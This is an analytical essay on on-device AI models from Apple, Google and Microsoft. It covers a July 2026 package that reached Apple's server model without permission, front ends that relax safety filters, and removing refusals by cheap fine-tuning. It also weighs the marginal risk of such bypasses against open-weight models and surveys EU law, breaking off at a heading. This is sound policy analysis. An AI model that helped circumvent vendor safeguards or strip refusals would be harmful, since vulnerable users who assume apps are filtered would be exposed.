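Apple lets any developer use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. To use the server model, developers have to meet eligibility requirements and request a managed entitlement, a permission Apple grants for their apps, according to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*. Users can raise their daily limit on server requests by paying for an iCloud+ subscription.

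Eligibility depends on the size of the developer's business. In the Apple forum thread *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, a developer objected that Apple counts downloads over the whole life of an account, which punishes long-standing developers. An Apple engineer replied that the on-device model was open to everyone and suggested filing a feedback report about the server model.

Daring Fireball's *TwoMillionKit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a developer published a package that let Mac apps use Apple's server model without the required permission. That permission is a commercial restriction, not a content filter. Apple grants it to developers in its Small Business Program who have fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads.

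Apple checks this permission app by app, which works as long as apps have no other way to reach the server model. Once the vendor also offers the model through a general-purpose tool that anyone may use, other software can reach it through that tool, and it is hard to tell on whose behalf the tool is making a request. The vendor could require the same permission from everything that uses the tool, but that would make the tool much less useful to its intended users. The per-app rule still holds for Mac App Store apps, because they run in a sandbox that cuts them off from most of the system.

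The daily limit is more robust because it applies whichever program sends the request. Content filters also cover every request if they run in the service behind all the interfaces, but a filter built into one interface checks only the requests sent through it. Apple's on-device filters run in the service, since they also block requests sent through Apple's command-line tool. A vendor that adds a new interface can therefore weaken its rules about who may use the model without weakening its rules about what the model may write.

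### What the terms cover

Vendors also rely on acceptable use policies, in which a model's developer states what people may do with it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a preliminary analysis of 30 developers' policies, points out that public computers, websites and social media had such policies long before language models, and that enforcement is uneven. Enforcement is likely to be even more uneven for a model that runs offline, because the vendor normally can't see the requests.

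Apple has three relevant sets of terms. Its developer agreement covers people who build apps. A legal notice comes with its command-line tool, and a developer quotes it in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*. The usage terms for Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features, cover everyone who uses them. For Chrome's Prompt API, the relevant document is Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

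| Terms | Whom they bind | What they forbid or restrict | Enforcement if the device is offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's developer agreement | Developers who accept it | Generating unlawful or harmful content; training other models on the output; programmatic use without express permission | Apple can act against the developer and the published app |
| Notice for Apple's command-line tool | People who use the tool | Programmatic use without express permission | Only if the use becomes public, for example in a published app |
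| Apple Intelligence usage terms | Everyone who uses the features | Excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent or illegal use | Apple has to learn of the misuse some other way |
| Google's policy | Developers who use the Prompt API, and possibly visitors to their sites | Dangerous or illegal activity, and some lawful content | Google can inspect public websites but not private prompts |

Microsoft refers users of Phi Silica to its codes of conduct, one for organisations and another for individuals. These have the same enforcement problem, because Phi Silica keeps both prompts and answers on the PC.

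### Apple's "reasonable guardrails"

Developers who use the Foundation Models framework agree to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. Apple keeps the requirements on a separate web page and may change them.

The duty predates this year's rules. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces an earlier version of the clause, which contains the same phrase and also required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current model. The present clause omits that requirement, which is consistent with Apple's decision to drop adapters, although the agreement still defines the word "adapter".

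The earlier clause referred to "the model" that the framework uses, and the current one refers to "a model". The difference could matter because the framework now gives apps access to several models, including other companies'. Read literally, the new wording requires a developer to maintain guardrails no matter which model the app calls. On 8 June, the day it announced the command-line tool, Apple moved its AI terms into their own subsection and revised those on access to its models, according to AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026).

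Apple capitalises the agreement's defined terms but not "reasonable guardrails", so developers have to work out for themselves what is reasonable. The word "maintain" suggests that they need guardrails of their own. The developer of an alternative front end could argue that Apple's filters are enough, but those filters are on by default, so the duty would then require almost nothing. Apple's 2025 advice to developers includes safety instructions and limits on what users can enter, which are examples of what developers' own guardrails might be.

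The relaxed filter setting is a harder case. Apple offers it both to apps with a good reason and a narrow purpose, such as a news app that summarises articles about crime, and to general chat tools that have neither and use it for every request. The developer of such a chat tool would have more trouble calling the remaining guardrails reasonable.

Other clauses cover more serious bypasses. Developers may not create software that disables or interferes with the security or authentication mechanisms in Apple's systems, or that enables others to do so. This would probably rule out a tool for extracting protected weights. Apps may use only the interfaces that Apple documents. A front end like apfel, which uses the public framework, does not obviously break either rule.

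The agreement also forbids using or prompting Apple's software in a way that developers know, or reasonably should know, produces unlawful or harmful content. This rule suits an app with a built-in prompt, because the developer wrote the prompt and can test it. It suits a chat tool less well, because the developer doesn't know what people will type, and a person who downloads the finished tool has normally never accepted the developer agreement.

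Apple can enforce these rules because it controls distribution. It chooses which apps to carry in its store. Developers can also distribute Mac apps outside the store with an Apple certificate, which Apple can revoke, although a Mac has to go online to detect this. Apple can use these controls without seeing any prompts, so they work for on-device models too. They work least well on a tool whose source code is public, because people can build it themselves.

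### Does a server for programs permit programmatic use?

The notice for Apple's command-line tool forbids people to "programmatically access or use Apple models" except where Apple has expressly permitted it. The developer agreement has almost the same wording. Taken literally, the ban covers every app that calls the framework. The permission for apps presumably comes from the framework's documentation. The command-line tool is less straightforward, because its local server exists to accept requests from other programs.

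In August 2026 a developer asked Apple whether an app sold to the public could use that server. The app would give other developers an AI agent. The developer promised to use only official interfaces, run the server on the user's own Mac, draw on the user's own quota, and keep Apple's limits in place. The thread has no answer from Apple.

There is a good argument that Apple permits other programs to connect to the server. Apple built it, gave it a format that many programs already use, and encouraged people to write scripts with the tool, so it would be odd to forbid those connections. But the notice requires express permission, and shipping a feature is at most implied permission. Apple might also accept people connecting their own scripts but object to companies building products on the server.

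The developer's app would also use the server model, which makes it harder for Apple to simply say yes. If any published app may reach that model through the command-line tool, the eligibility rule no longer excludes developers who can distribute outside the Mac App Store. Apple may hesitate for this reason, but that is a guess. Until Apple clarifies the rule, cautious developers will probably avoid the server model and others will use it, although the filters apply equally to both groups.

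### Terms for the person at the keyboard

Apple's usage terms bind anyone who uses Apple Intelligence. The terms don't list forbidden subjects. Apple may slow down, restrict or suspend "unreasonable use", which it judges by the volume, frequency and complexity of requests, the demand on its systems, and patterns of use. It may also investigate violations and end a person's access.

These criteria fit the server models well, because Apple can count requests without reading them, but they fit the on-device model poorly. Someone who sends the on-device model 10,000 requests in a night uses their own electricity and puts no load on Apple's systems, and Apple's documentation describes such use as unlimited. Measures of volume also fail to identify someone who sends a single request for help with a scam.

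The terms also list automated use alongside fraudulent and illegal use, although Apple now ships a tool for automating the model. The two are compatible because the terms allow Apple to restrict such use but don't require it to. Still, the terms give people who write scripts little idea of where the limit is.

Apple could enforce the terms on the device by having its software check for misuse and switch features off. That would work offline, but the phone would have to keep some record of what its owner asked, or at least a count of blocked requests. People who value an on-device model for its privacy might object even if the record never left the phone. People could also lose features because of the filters' false alarms.

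Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is much more specific about content. It bars people from generating material that relates to child sexual abuse or facilitates violent extremism, self-harm, non-consensual intimate imagery or illegal activities. It applies to Google products and services that refer to it. In a help page with the same title, Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations. Google counts attempts to get around safety protections as compromising the security of its services.

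Chromium's security FAQ, by contrast, doesn't treat the guardrails as a security boundary. The two are consistent because the policy covers how people behave, while the FAQ covers which flaws engineers should fix as vulnerabilities. But reviewers can act only on what reaches Google. Chrome counts calls to the Prompt API's functions, according to Bogadi, but these counts don't include what people asked. People can also use Chrome without signing in, so there may be no account to suspend. Google's best chance of enforcing the policy is against public websites, where it can read the code and try the feature.

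### Mozilla's objection to rules on a web interface

The Prompt API is meant to become a shared interface for the web, so that one page can use whichever model the visitor's browser provides. In April 2026, Bogadi proposed releasing it to all websites in Chrome 148. The proposal recorded a negative position from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, no position from the developers of Safari's engine, and strong support from web developers. Microsoft planned to offer the same interface in Edge with a different model.

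Developers who use the Prompt API have to agree to Google's usage policy. In a rebuttal covered by CyberInsider, Jake Archibald of Mozilla noted that the policy forbids some things that aren't necessarily illegal, such as generating "disturbing" content. In an article excerpted on kitty.ly, he calls this a bad direction for the web and a "worrying precedent" for more interfaces with rules that differ from browser to browser.

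The objection is stronger for models built into browsers than for cloud models, because a company that rents a cloud model chooses its supplier and accepts that supplier's terms, but a website can't choose its visitors' browsers. If Google, Microsoft and others each attached their own policy to the same function, the author of a horror-fiction site would have to follow all of them or turn some visitors away. Web pages can already ask to use a visitor's camera or location, both of which people can abuse, and the usual safeguards are the visitor's permission and the law.

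In Google's defence, a language model writes new text, whereas a camera only records what is in front of it. The company that supplied the model may be blamed for that text. A policy makes clear that the supplier didn't approve of the misuse, and gives it grounds to act against a site built around abuse. A policy that forbade only illegal uses might achieve most of this, and would also meet part of Archibald's objection.

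Archibald's other complaint was that websites would come to depend on Gemini Nano's particular behaviour, which would put pressure on Apple and Mozilla to license it. Google's engineers did answer this complaint. The issue came up again around the end of April, when Alex Russell, supporting Edge's concerns, suggested switching the interface off in Chrome 148 and returning to trials. Russell doubted that websites could rely on a model that might change without notice. Reilly Grant, who works on the interface at Google, replied that "the browser picks the model", because sharing one model saves people from downloading a large file for every site. Grant was reluctant to tell websites even which version they had, fearing that they would start treating visitors differently depending on their browser.

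Rick Byers (2026), another Chrome engineer, opposed switching the interface off because Chrome usually reserves that step for emergencies that significantly harm users. He preferred to fix incompatibilities as they appeared, and was willing to let Chrome break websites that relied too heavily on one model's quirks. By then some users had the release, and the rest were days away from getting it.

These replies are about compatibility and don't address the usage policy, but they strengthen Archibald's point about it. If the browser picks the model and each model has its own rules, the browser also picks the rules, and a website that doesn't know which model it is using can't be sure which rules it has agreed to.

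## How much risk a bypass adds when open models are freely available

Technical controls and licence terms can both fail, so someone may get a built-in model to answer without a filter. The added danger depends on what that person could have done without the built-in model. Many open-weight models are free for anyone to download and run, and a person who runs one at home has no vendor's filter to bypass.

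The usual measure here is marginal risk, the risk something adds beyond what people could already do without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus has emerged in favour of judging greater openness this way, by comparison with closed models and other existing technologies. Applied to built-in models, the comparison gives an argument that a bypass matters little:

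1. People can download open-weight models that are as capable as the built-in ones, or more so.
2. Anyone who wants harmful output can use those models.
3. The built-in model offers such a person nothing more.

If all of this is true, the marginal risk of a bypass is close to zero. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that releasing a model's weights adds minimal risk if the model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible. The framework covers only open models close to the strongest available, which excludes anything the size of a built-in model, but the same reasoning applies to smaller models. However, it applies only to people who want harmful output and are willing to look for it, and many of the people a filter protects don't want such output or wouldn't go looking for it.

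### What people can already download

The comparison is easy for Edge because Microsoft also offers the browser's built-in model, Aion Instruct, as a free download. The same will be true of Windows once Aion Instruct replaces Phi Silica there.

Apple's models are harder to compare with open ones. In its *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025), Apple reported that its on-device model matched or surpassed open models of similar size. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, ranks that model ahead of Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B and about level with Qwen3 4B. Someone who bypassed Apple's filters in 2025 would therefore have gained a model roughly as capable as an ordinary one they could download for free.

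There is less evidence about Apple's current models. When Apple announced them, it compared AFM 3 Core only with its predecessor. Graders preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%, presumably with no preference on the rest. But open models have also improved since 2025. Simon's mathematics test does include open models, and Core Advanced came last, though it used about a third as much energy as the best open model. Apple advises against using its model for mathematics, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would do at a task like writing a convincing message.

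Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, gives a better idea of what small open models can do. Its two smallest versions, E2B and E4B, run on phones and have 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out large tables used only for lookups. The scores below are percentages from Google DeepMind's model card.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
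|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 85.2 | 67.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 29.1 |

E4B beats Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the previous generation, on all four tests, though Gemma 3 ran without step-by-step reasoning, which probably makes the newer models look better by comparison. People with a good graphics card can also run the 12- and 31-billion-parameter versions, which do much better on specialist subjects. On GPQA, the 31-billion version scored 84.3% and E2B scored 43.4%. Guessing would earn 25% because each question has four options, so E2B's score suggests a weak grasp of the science. Someone who wanted help with dangerous chemistry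 would have little reason to start with a model the size of the one in their phone.

### Gemini Nano 4 and Gemma 4

The open model closest to Google's built-in Android model is Google's own Gemma 4. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, called it "the base model for the next generation of Gemini Nano". Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, told developers that code they wrote for Gemma 4 would automatically work on phones with Gemini Nano 4. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the Fast version of Gemini Nano 4 builds on Gemma 4 E2B and the Full version on Gemma 4 E4B. The first phones with Gemini Nano 4 were Google's Pixel 11 series and Samsung's latest folding phones, according to Li, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*.

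None of this establishes that Gemini Nano and Gemma 4 have the same weights. "Base model" could mean that Google took Gemma 4's finished weights and trained them further, or that it trained two models with the same design. In the conference talk *Gemini Nano on device*, Google's Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) made the weaker claim that Gemini Nano uses the same architecture as Gemma 4. Google (2025) had likewise said that the previous version shared an architecture with the open Gemma 3n. Two models can share an architecture, which is the arrangement of their layers, without sharing any weights.

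Which reading is right hardly affects the marginal risk. Either way, people can download Google's Gemma 4, a model of the same size and generation as Gemini Nano 4, for free under the permissive Apache licence. Somebody who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would gain little knowledge or skill that Gemma 4 doesn't already offer. During the preview, Google's built-in AICore software ran Gemma 4 itself on supported phones so that developers could try features before Gemini Nano 4 arrived.

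The relationship between Gemini Nano 4's weights and Gemma 4's matters more for refusals. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and reported minimal policy violations at every size, but gave no rate. If Gemini Nano 4 started from Gemma 4's finished weights, that result is weak evidence of how it would behave without its filters. Google may have trained it further and compressed it differently, and either step can change what a model refuses.

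Researchers and attackers can also study a built-in model's open relative. Researchers can measure Gemma 4's refusals directly, which is difficult with Apple's model because of Apple's filters. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, they inherit the same flaws. A request worded to get around Gemma 4's refusals might therefore also work on Gemini Nano 4, although on a phone it would still have to get past AICore's filters.

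Apple's link with Google's open models is weaker, despite the two companies' collaboration. Simon found that Core Advanced's tokenizer has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3's. This suggests the two models split text in much the same way, but it isn't evidence that they share weights.

### How easily someone could use an open model instead

Nearly everyone with a recent device can run a free model. Gemma 4 E2B is a 2.58 GB file, according to Google. It generates 56 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, which is still faster than most people read. Google DeepMind advertises that both phone-sized versions of Gemma 4 run completely offline, and Google's AI Edge Gallery app lets people try them without writing code. Gemini Nano needs a fairly recent flagship phone, as Muntenescu and Gaymond explained, so nearly everyone who has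 the built-in model owns a device that could run the related open model.

Skill isn't much of a barrier either. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, who can make increasingly extensive changes to a model. But once a professional team has removed an open model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. Someone who wants to misuse a model can therefore get one that refuses less than a detached built-in model would, without altering anything.

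Some people can't install an open model, such as a child whose parents approve every app or a worker on a locked-down laptop. Others would ask for something harmful on impulse but wouldn't spend twenty minutes finding a model that answers. For these people, the built-in model's one real advantage is that it's already on the device, since Gemma 4 is also free and works offline. According to McCullough, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026.

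The value of that advantage depends on how the misuser bypasses the interface. An alternative front end that leaves the filters on is less useful to a misuser than an unfiltered download. Someone skilled enough to extract protected weights doesn't need a phone-sized model. The built-in model therefore offers almost nothing to a determined misuser, though it could help an impulsive one, mainly in an app that has relaxed the filters.

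### Near zero compared with what

Marginal risk is measured relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023, with a world that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A built-in model that writes fluent fraudulent emails when used outside the vendor's interface may add a fair amount of risk compared with the older world, but it adds next to none compared with a world that already has Gemma 4. The argument that a bypass is not a concern therefore depends on using the newer baseline.

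The newer baseline is the right one for deciding whether to try to prevent a particular bypass, because preventing it won't remove the open models. But it is a poor guide to whether the total risk is acceptable. If each of ten successive models raised some risk by 5% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the risk would end up 63% higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to slowly boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparing it with the last.

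The company that supplies a built-in model may also supply the open model used as the baseline for measuring a bypass's added risk, as Google does with Gemini Nano 4 and Gemma 4, and Microsoft does with Aion Instruct. If either company argued that bypassing its built-in model adds no risk, it would be largely right, but partly because it chose to publish an open model itself. The risk of that choice belongs in the assessment of the open release. If a company dismissed that risk because other firms had already released open models, and then dismissed the risk of a bypass because of its own release, it would never count the risk of publishing.

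The comparison between built-in and open models also needs repeating, because built-in models improve with each release. They can improve without getting larger. Aion Instruct, for example, is smaller than Phi Silica but can take in much more text. So far, open models have remained much more capable than any model built into a phone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open models only 6 to 12 months behind the strongest closed models.

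That lead could shrink for some dangerous subjects if open developers became more careful than the vendors of built-in models. Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI, has shown signs of more care. It let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations. If others filtered dangerous knowledge out of their open models and a vendor left it in a built-in one, a bypass would add more risk. But nobody can withdraw the open models that people have already downloaded, so the baseline can't fall below what those models can do.

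### Who would be worse off

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and then the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that people often disagreed about misuse because they had covered different steps and made different assumptions. People can easily disagree about a bypass for the same reason if one is thinking of a fraudster and another of a lonely teenager.

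Suppose a person's chance of causing or suffering some harm is *b* if the bypass exists and *a* if it doesn't, with every other tool available in both cases. The marginal risk is the sum of *b* − *a* over everybody. Open models make *a* high for people who are looking for harmful output, so a bypass can add little risk for them, but *a* stays low for people who would never look, however many open models there are.

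The following numbers are invented to show how a bypass could affect more ordinary users than fraudsters. Suppose 90% of 1,000 would-be fraudsters could get usable text from open models, and a bypass raises that to 90.5%, which is 5 more people. Suppose also that a million other people use an app that has weakened the built-in protections, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, get a harmful answer that they didn't want and that the original protections would have stopped.

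The argument that a bypass adds little risk when open models are freely available works for deliberate misusers. The evidence on ability is fairly good, since open models are at least comparable to built-in ones and the larger open models are much stronger. The evidence on how misusers behave is poorer. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still calls the counterfactual risk unclear in 2026. But that uncertainty is about how much risk open models add, and a bypassed built-in model would have to add risk beyond that.

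A bypass can still add risk for ordinary users of a third-party app, even when open models such as Gemma 4 are freely available, because these users aren't choosing between sources of harmful output. A child who asks a homework app about dieting, or an adult in distress who confides in a journal app, may assume that the app is filtered because its model comes from Apple or Google. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* makes a related point about AI companies that lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Accidents such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt probably increase with the number of users, so a second badly protected model does further harm even if the first is just as bad.

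The added risk to these users depends on what the app's developer would otherwise have done. Gaymond estimated that the models Google ships on phones take up 3 to 4 GB in total, which is a lot to add to a single app. An app that uses a built-in model doesn't need to include its own, so more developers can offer a chat feature, including some who have given little thought to safety. The built-in model adds risk if they would otherwise have left the feature out, but using it with its filters on makes people safer if they would otherwise have packaged an open model with no filter.

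Both cases are realistic, and the journal app's developer on Apple's forum was considering something like the second. The balance depends on how many apps relax or bypass the filters and how many of their users are vulnerable. Apple and Google could estimate the number of such apps from their own stores.

An attacker who controls someone's device could have malicious software use the built-in model instead of bringing its own. The model's presence is a more serious advantage here, because downloading several gigabytes or regularly contacting an AI service might reveal the attack. Content filters would help only a little, because the attacker's requests can look harmless.

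Even so, there are reasons to expect a small added risk for this group. Software that can already read someone's messages can usually send them elsewhere, where the attacker can run a far stronger model. Access controls also limit the attacker. According to the published notes on Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk, Google's interface, as of August 2026, accepts requests only from the app in the foreground. Gaymond added that AICore can attribute battery use to the apps that call it. These reasons are based on how the systems work, and benchmark scores can't confirm them.

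The last group is people affected by what a user does, such as the targets of scams or harassment. The bypass adds to their risk only if the user wouldn't have used another model anyway. If a fraudster would otherwise have used an open model, the bypass leaves the victim no worse off. But a classmate is worse off if a pupil uses the model on a phone to write insults about them and wouldn't have bothered to install another one. The built-in models' limits do little to prevent insults or scam emails. Defences such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments protect people better, and they work in much the same way whichever model wrote the text.

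A confirmed case of harm from a bypassed built-in model would be better evidence than most of this reasoning, but one would be hard to recognise because the victim sees only the message. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't trace misuse back to its source, and that people can run these models without labelling the output as AI-generated. Vendors who never see the prompts sent to their built-in models have much the same problem. To find out which model wrote a message, an investigator would usually have to examine the sender's device, and even that might not be enough if the system, like AICore, keeps no record of prompts and answers.

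## What the law requires of vendors and of those who build on their models

Proving which model wrote a harmful message leaves open who must pay for the harm and whether anyone broke a rule. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates companies that supply models, and a new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The Digital Markets Act partly works against these protections because it requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. The United States leaves most of these questions to state law and the courts.

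### The AI Act's duties for model providers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic).

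Training compute is commonly estimated as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 3 billion weights passes the threshold at about 5.6 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a recent model. The built-in text models are therefore very likely covered. The Commission excludes models that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. A vendor might claim this exclusion for a model meant only for summaries and proofreading, but the claim would be hard to defend because the model answers whatever prompt an app sends it.

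The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Apple would therefore be the provider of its third-generation models even though it built them with Google.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider has to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give app developers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative inside it. None of these duties concerns what the model refuses or whether a filter checks its answers, so a vendor could remove every filter from its built-in model and still comply with them, as long as the documentation was accurate.

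The EU AI Act's duties that would be relevant to a bypass apply only to models with "systemic risk". Providers of those models must test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 3 billion weights would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. One with 20 billion would need about 83 trillion, or more if it used only some of its weights at a time, as Apple's larger model does.

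A model this small might still end up in the stricter class in two ways, though neither looks likely. First, the Commission can designate a model whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones, and a model on more than 140 million devices has wide reach. Second, if a vendor distilled its built-in model from a frontier model (trained the small model to imitate the large one), one could argue that the two share a classification. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it concedes that distillation makes the boundary between models hard to draw.

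The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for providers since 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports, and it can impose fines. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline does not apply to Apple's current models, which came out this September.

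An app built on the model is a separate "AI system" with its own duties. A chatbot's users must now be told that they are dealing with AI. Although the Act exempts most free and open-source systems, this rule still applies to them, so a hobbyist's chat program must comply too. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office therefore oversees Siri on Apple's model, while a national authority oversees a third-party front end on the same model.

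The Act also bans some practices outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The ninth, which takes effect this month, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A chat program designed to keep lonely teenagers talking might count as exploiting a vulnerability, but one that gives a teenager a single bad answer probably doesn't.

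### When someone who changes a model becomes a provider

A person who retrains someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute may instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

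Hardly anyone who adapts a built-in model will come close to a third of 10²³ FLOP. By the same 6*ND* estimate, training an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 370,000 times less.

For most adapters this is a sensible result, since a company shouldn't have to file documentation with EU regulators for training a model to follow its house style. But removing a model's refusals also takes little compute, so a developer who deliberately does this and publishes the result stays just as far below the threshold. Compute is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities but a poor one for weakened safeguards. The significant-change test might apply to such a developer in theory, because it mentions systemic risk, but a phone-sized model poses little systemic risk.

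Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

Open release also reduces the original provider's duties. A provider that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, without monetising the model, does not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Microsoft's Aion Instruct has a qualifying licence, but it is less clear whether Microsoft "monetises" the model, because it also builds it into a commercial operating system.

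### How the Product Liability Directive works

The AI Act doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for a law. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Green member who wants such rules argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it blows up at home.

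For now, the main law is the Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the EU market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. It left unclear whether software was a product, but the new directive counts software as one, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

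The cut-off date is hard to apply to software that arrives by update. A laptop sold in November 2026 falls under the old rules. If Windows then receives a new language model in January 2027, as Microsoft plans, courts will have to decide which rules apply. A claimant could argue that the model is itself a product placed on the market in January, or that the update modified Windows so substantially that the law should treat it as new.

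A claimant can recover for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't support a claim by themselves, so someone who loses money to a scam email that a built-in model wrote has no claim under these rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim expected. A court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals (the explanatory notes that open an EU law) give the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example. Warnings count, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor that writes "not a source of world knowledge" in its documentation doesn't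 escape liability when people ask the model about the world, as they obviously will.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails for software within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Control also covers components that other companies add with the manufacturer's consent. A manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible or failing to forbid it, so a public programming interface doesn't by itself make Apple liable for every app that calls it.

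Anyone else who makes a **substantial modification** to a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the result commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test covers the removal of a model's refusals much better than the AI Act's compute threshold does, because training them away increases the hazard however little compute it takes.

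If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though the victim's own fault can reduce the award. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract, so licence terms that forbid a particular use are not a defence in themselves. They may still influence which uses a court finds foreseeable.

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds volunteers' code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code.

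### A teenager, a free chat program and a built-in model

Suppose a volunteer in the Netherlands publishes a free, open-source chat program that has no advertising and collects no data. The program sends each question to the language model built into the user's computer. A 15-year-old asks how to lose weight quickly, gets a dangerously strict diet plan, follows it, and spends a week in hospital. The computer, its operating system and the chat program all went on the market in 2027.

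In every version of this case, the Directive doesn't cover the volunteer's program, so the family has no claim against the volunteer under it. The family could still sue the volunteer or the vendor under national negligence law, which the Directive doesn't change.

Any claim against the vendor, whichever route the program takes to the model, must overcome the objection that the model's output is information and not a product. Under the Directive's recitals, information such as the content of e-books and media files is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A diet plan from a language model is probably more like the behaviour of a machine than a newspaper column. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the vendor's product generated the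 plan without the vendor writing or checking it. But the Directive does not settle the question, and a vendor's lawyers would certainly raise the objection.

#### With the filters active

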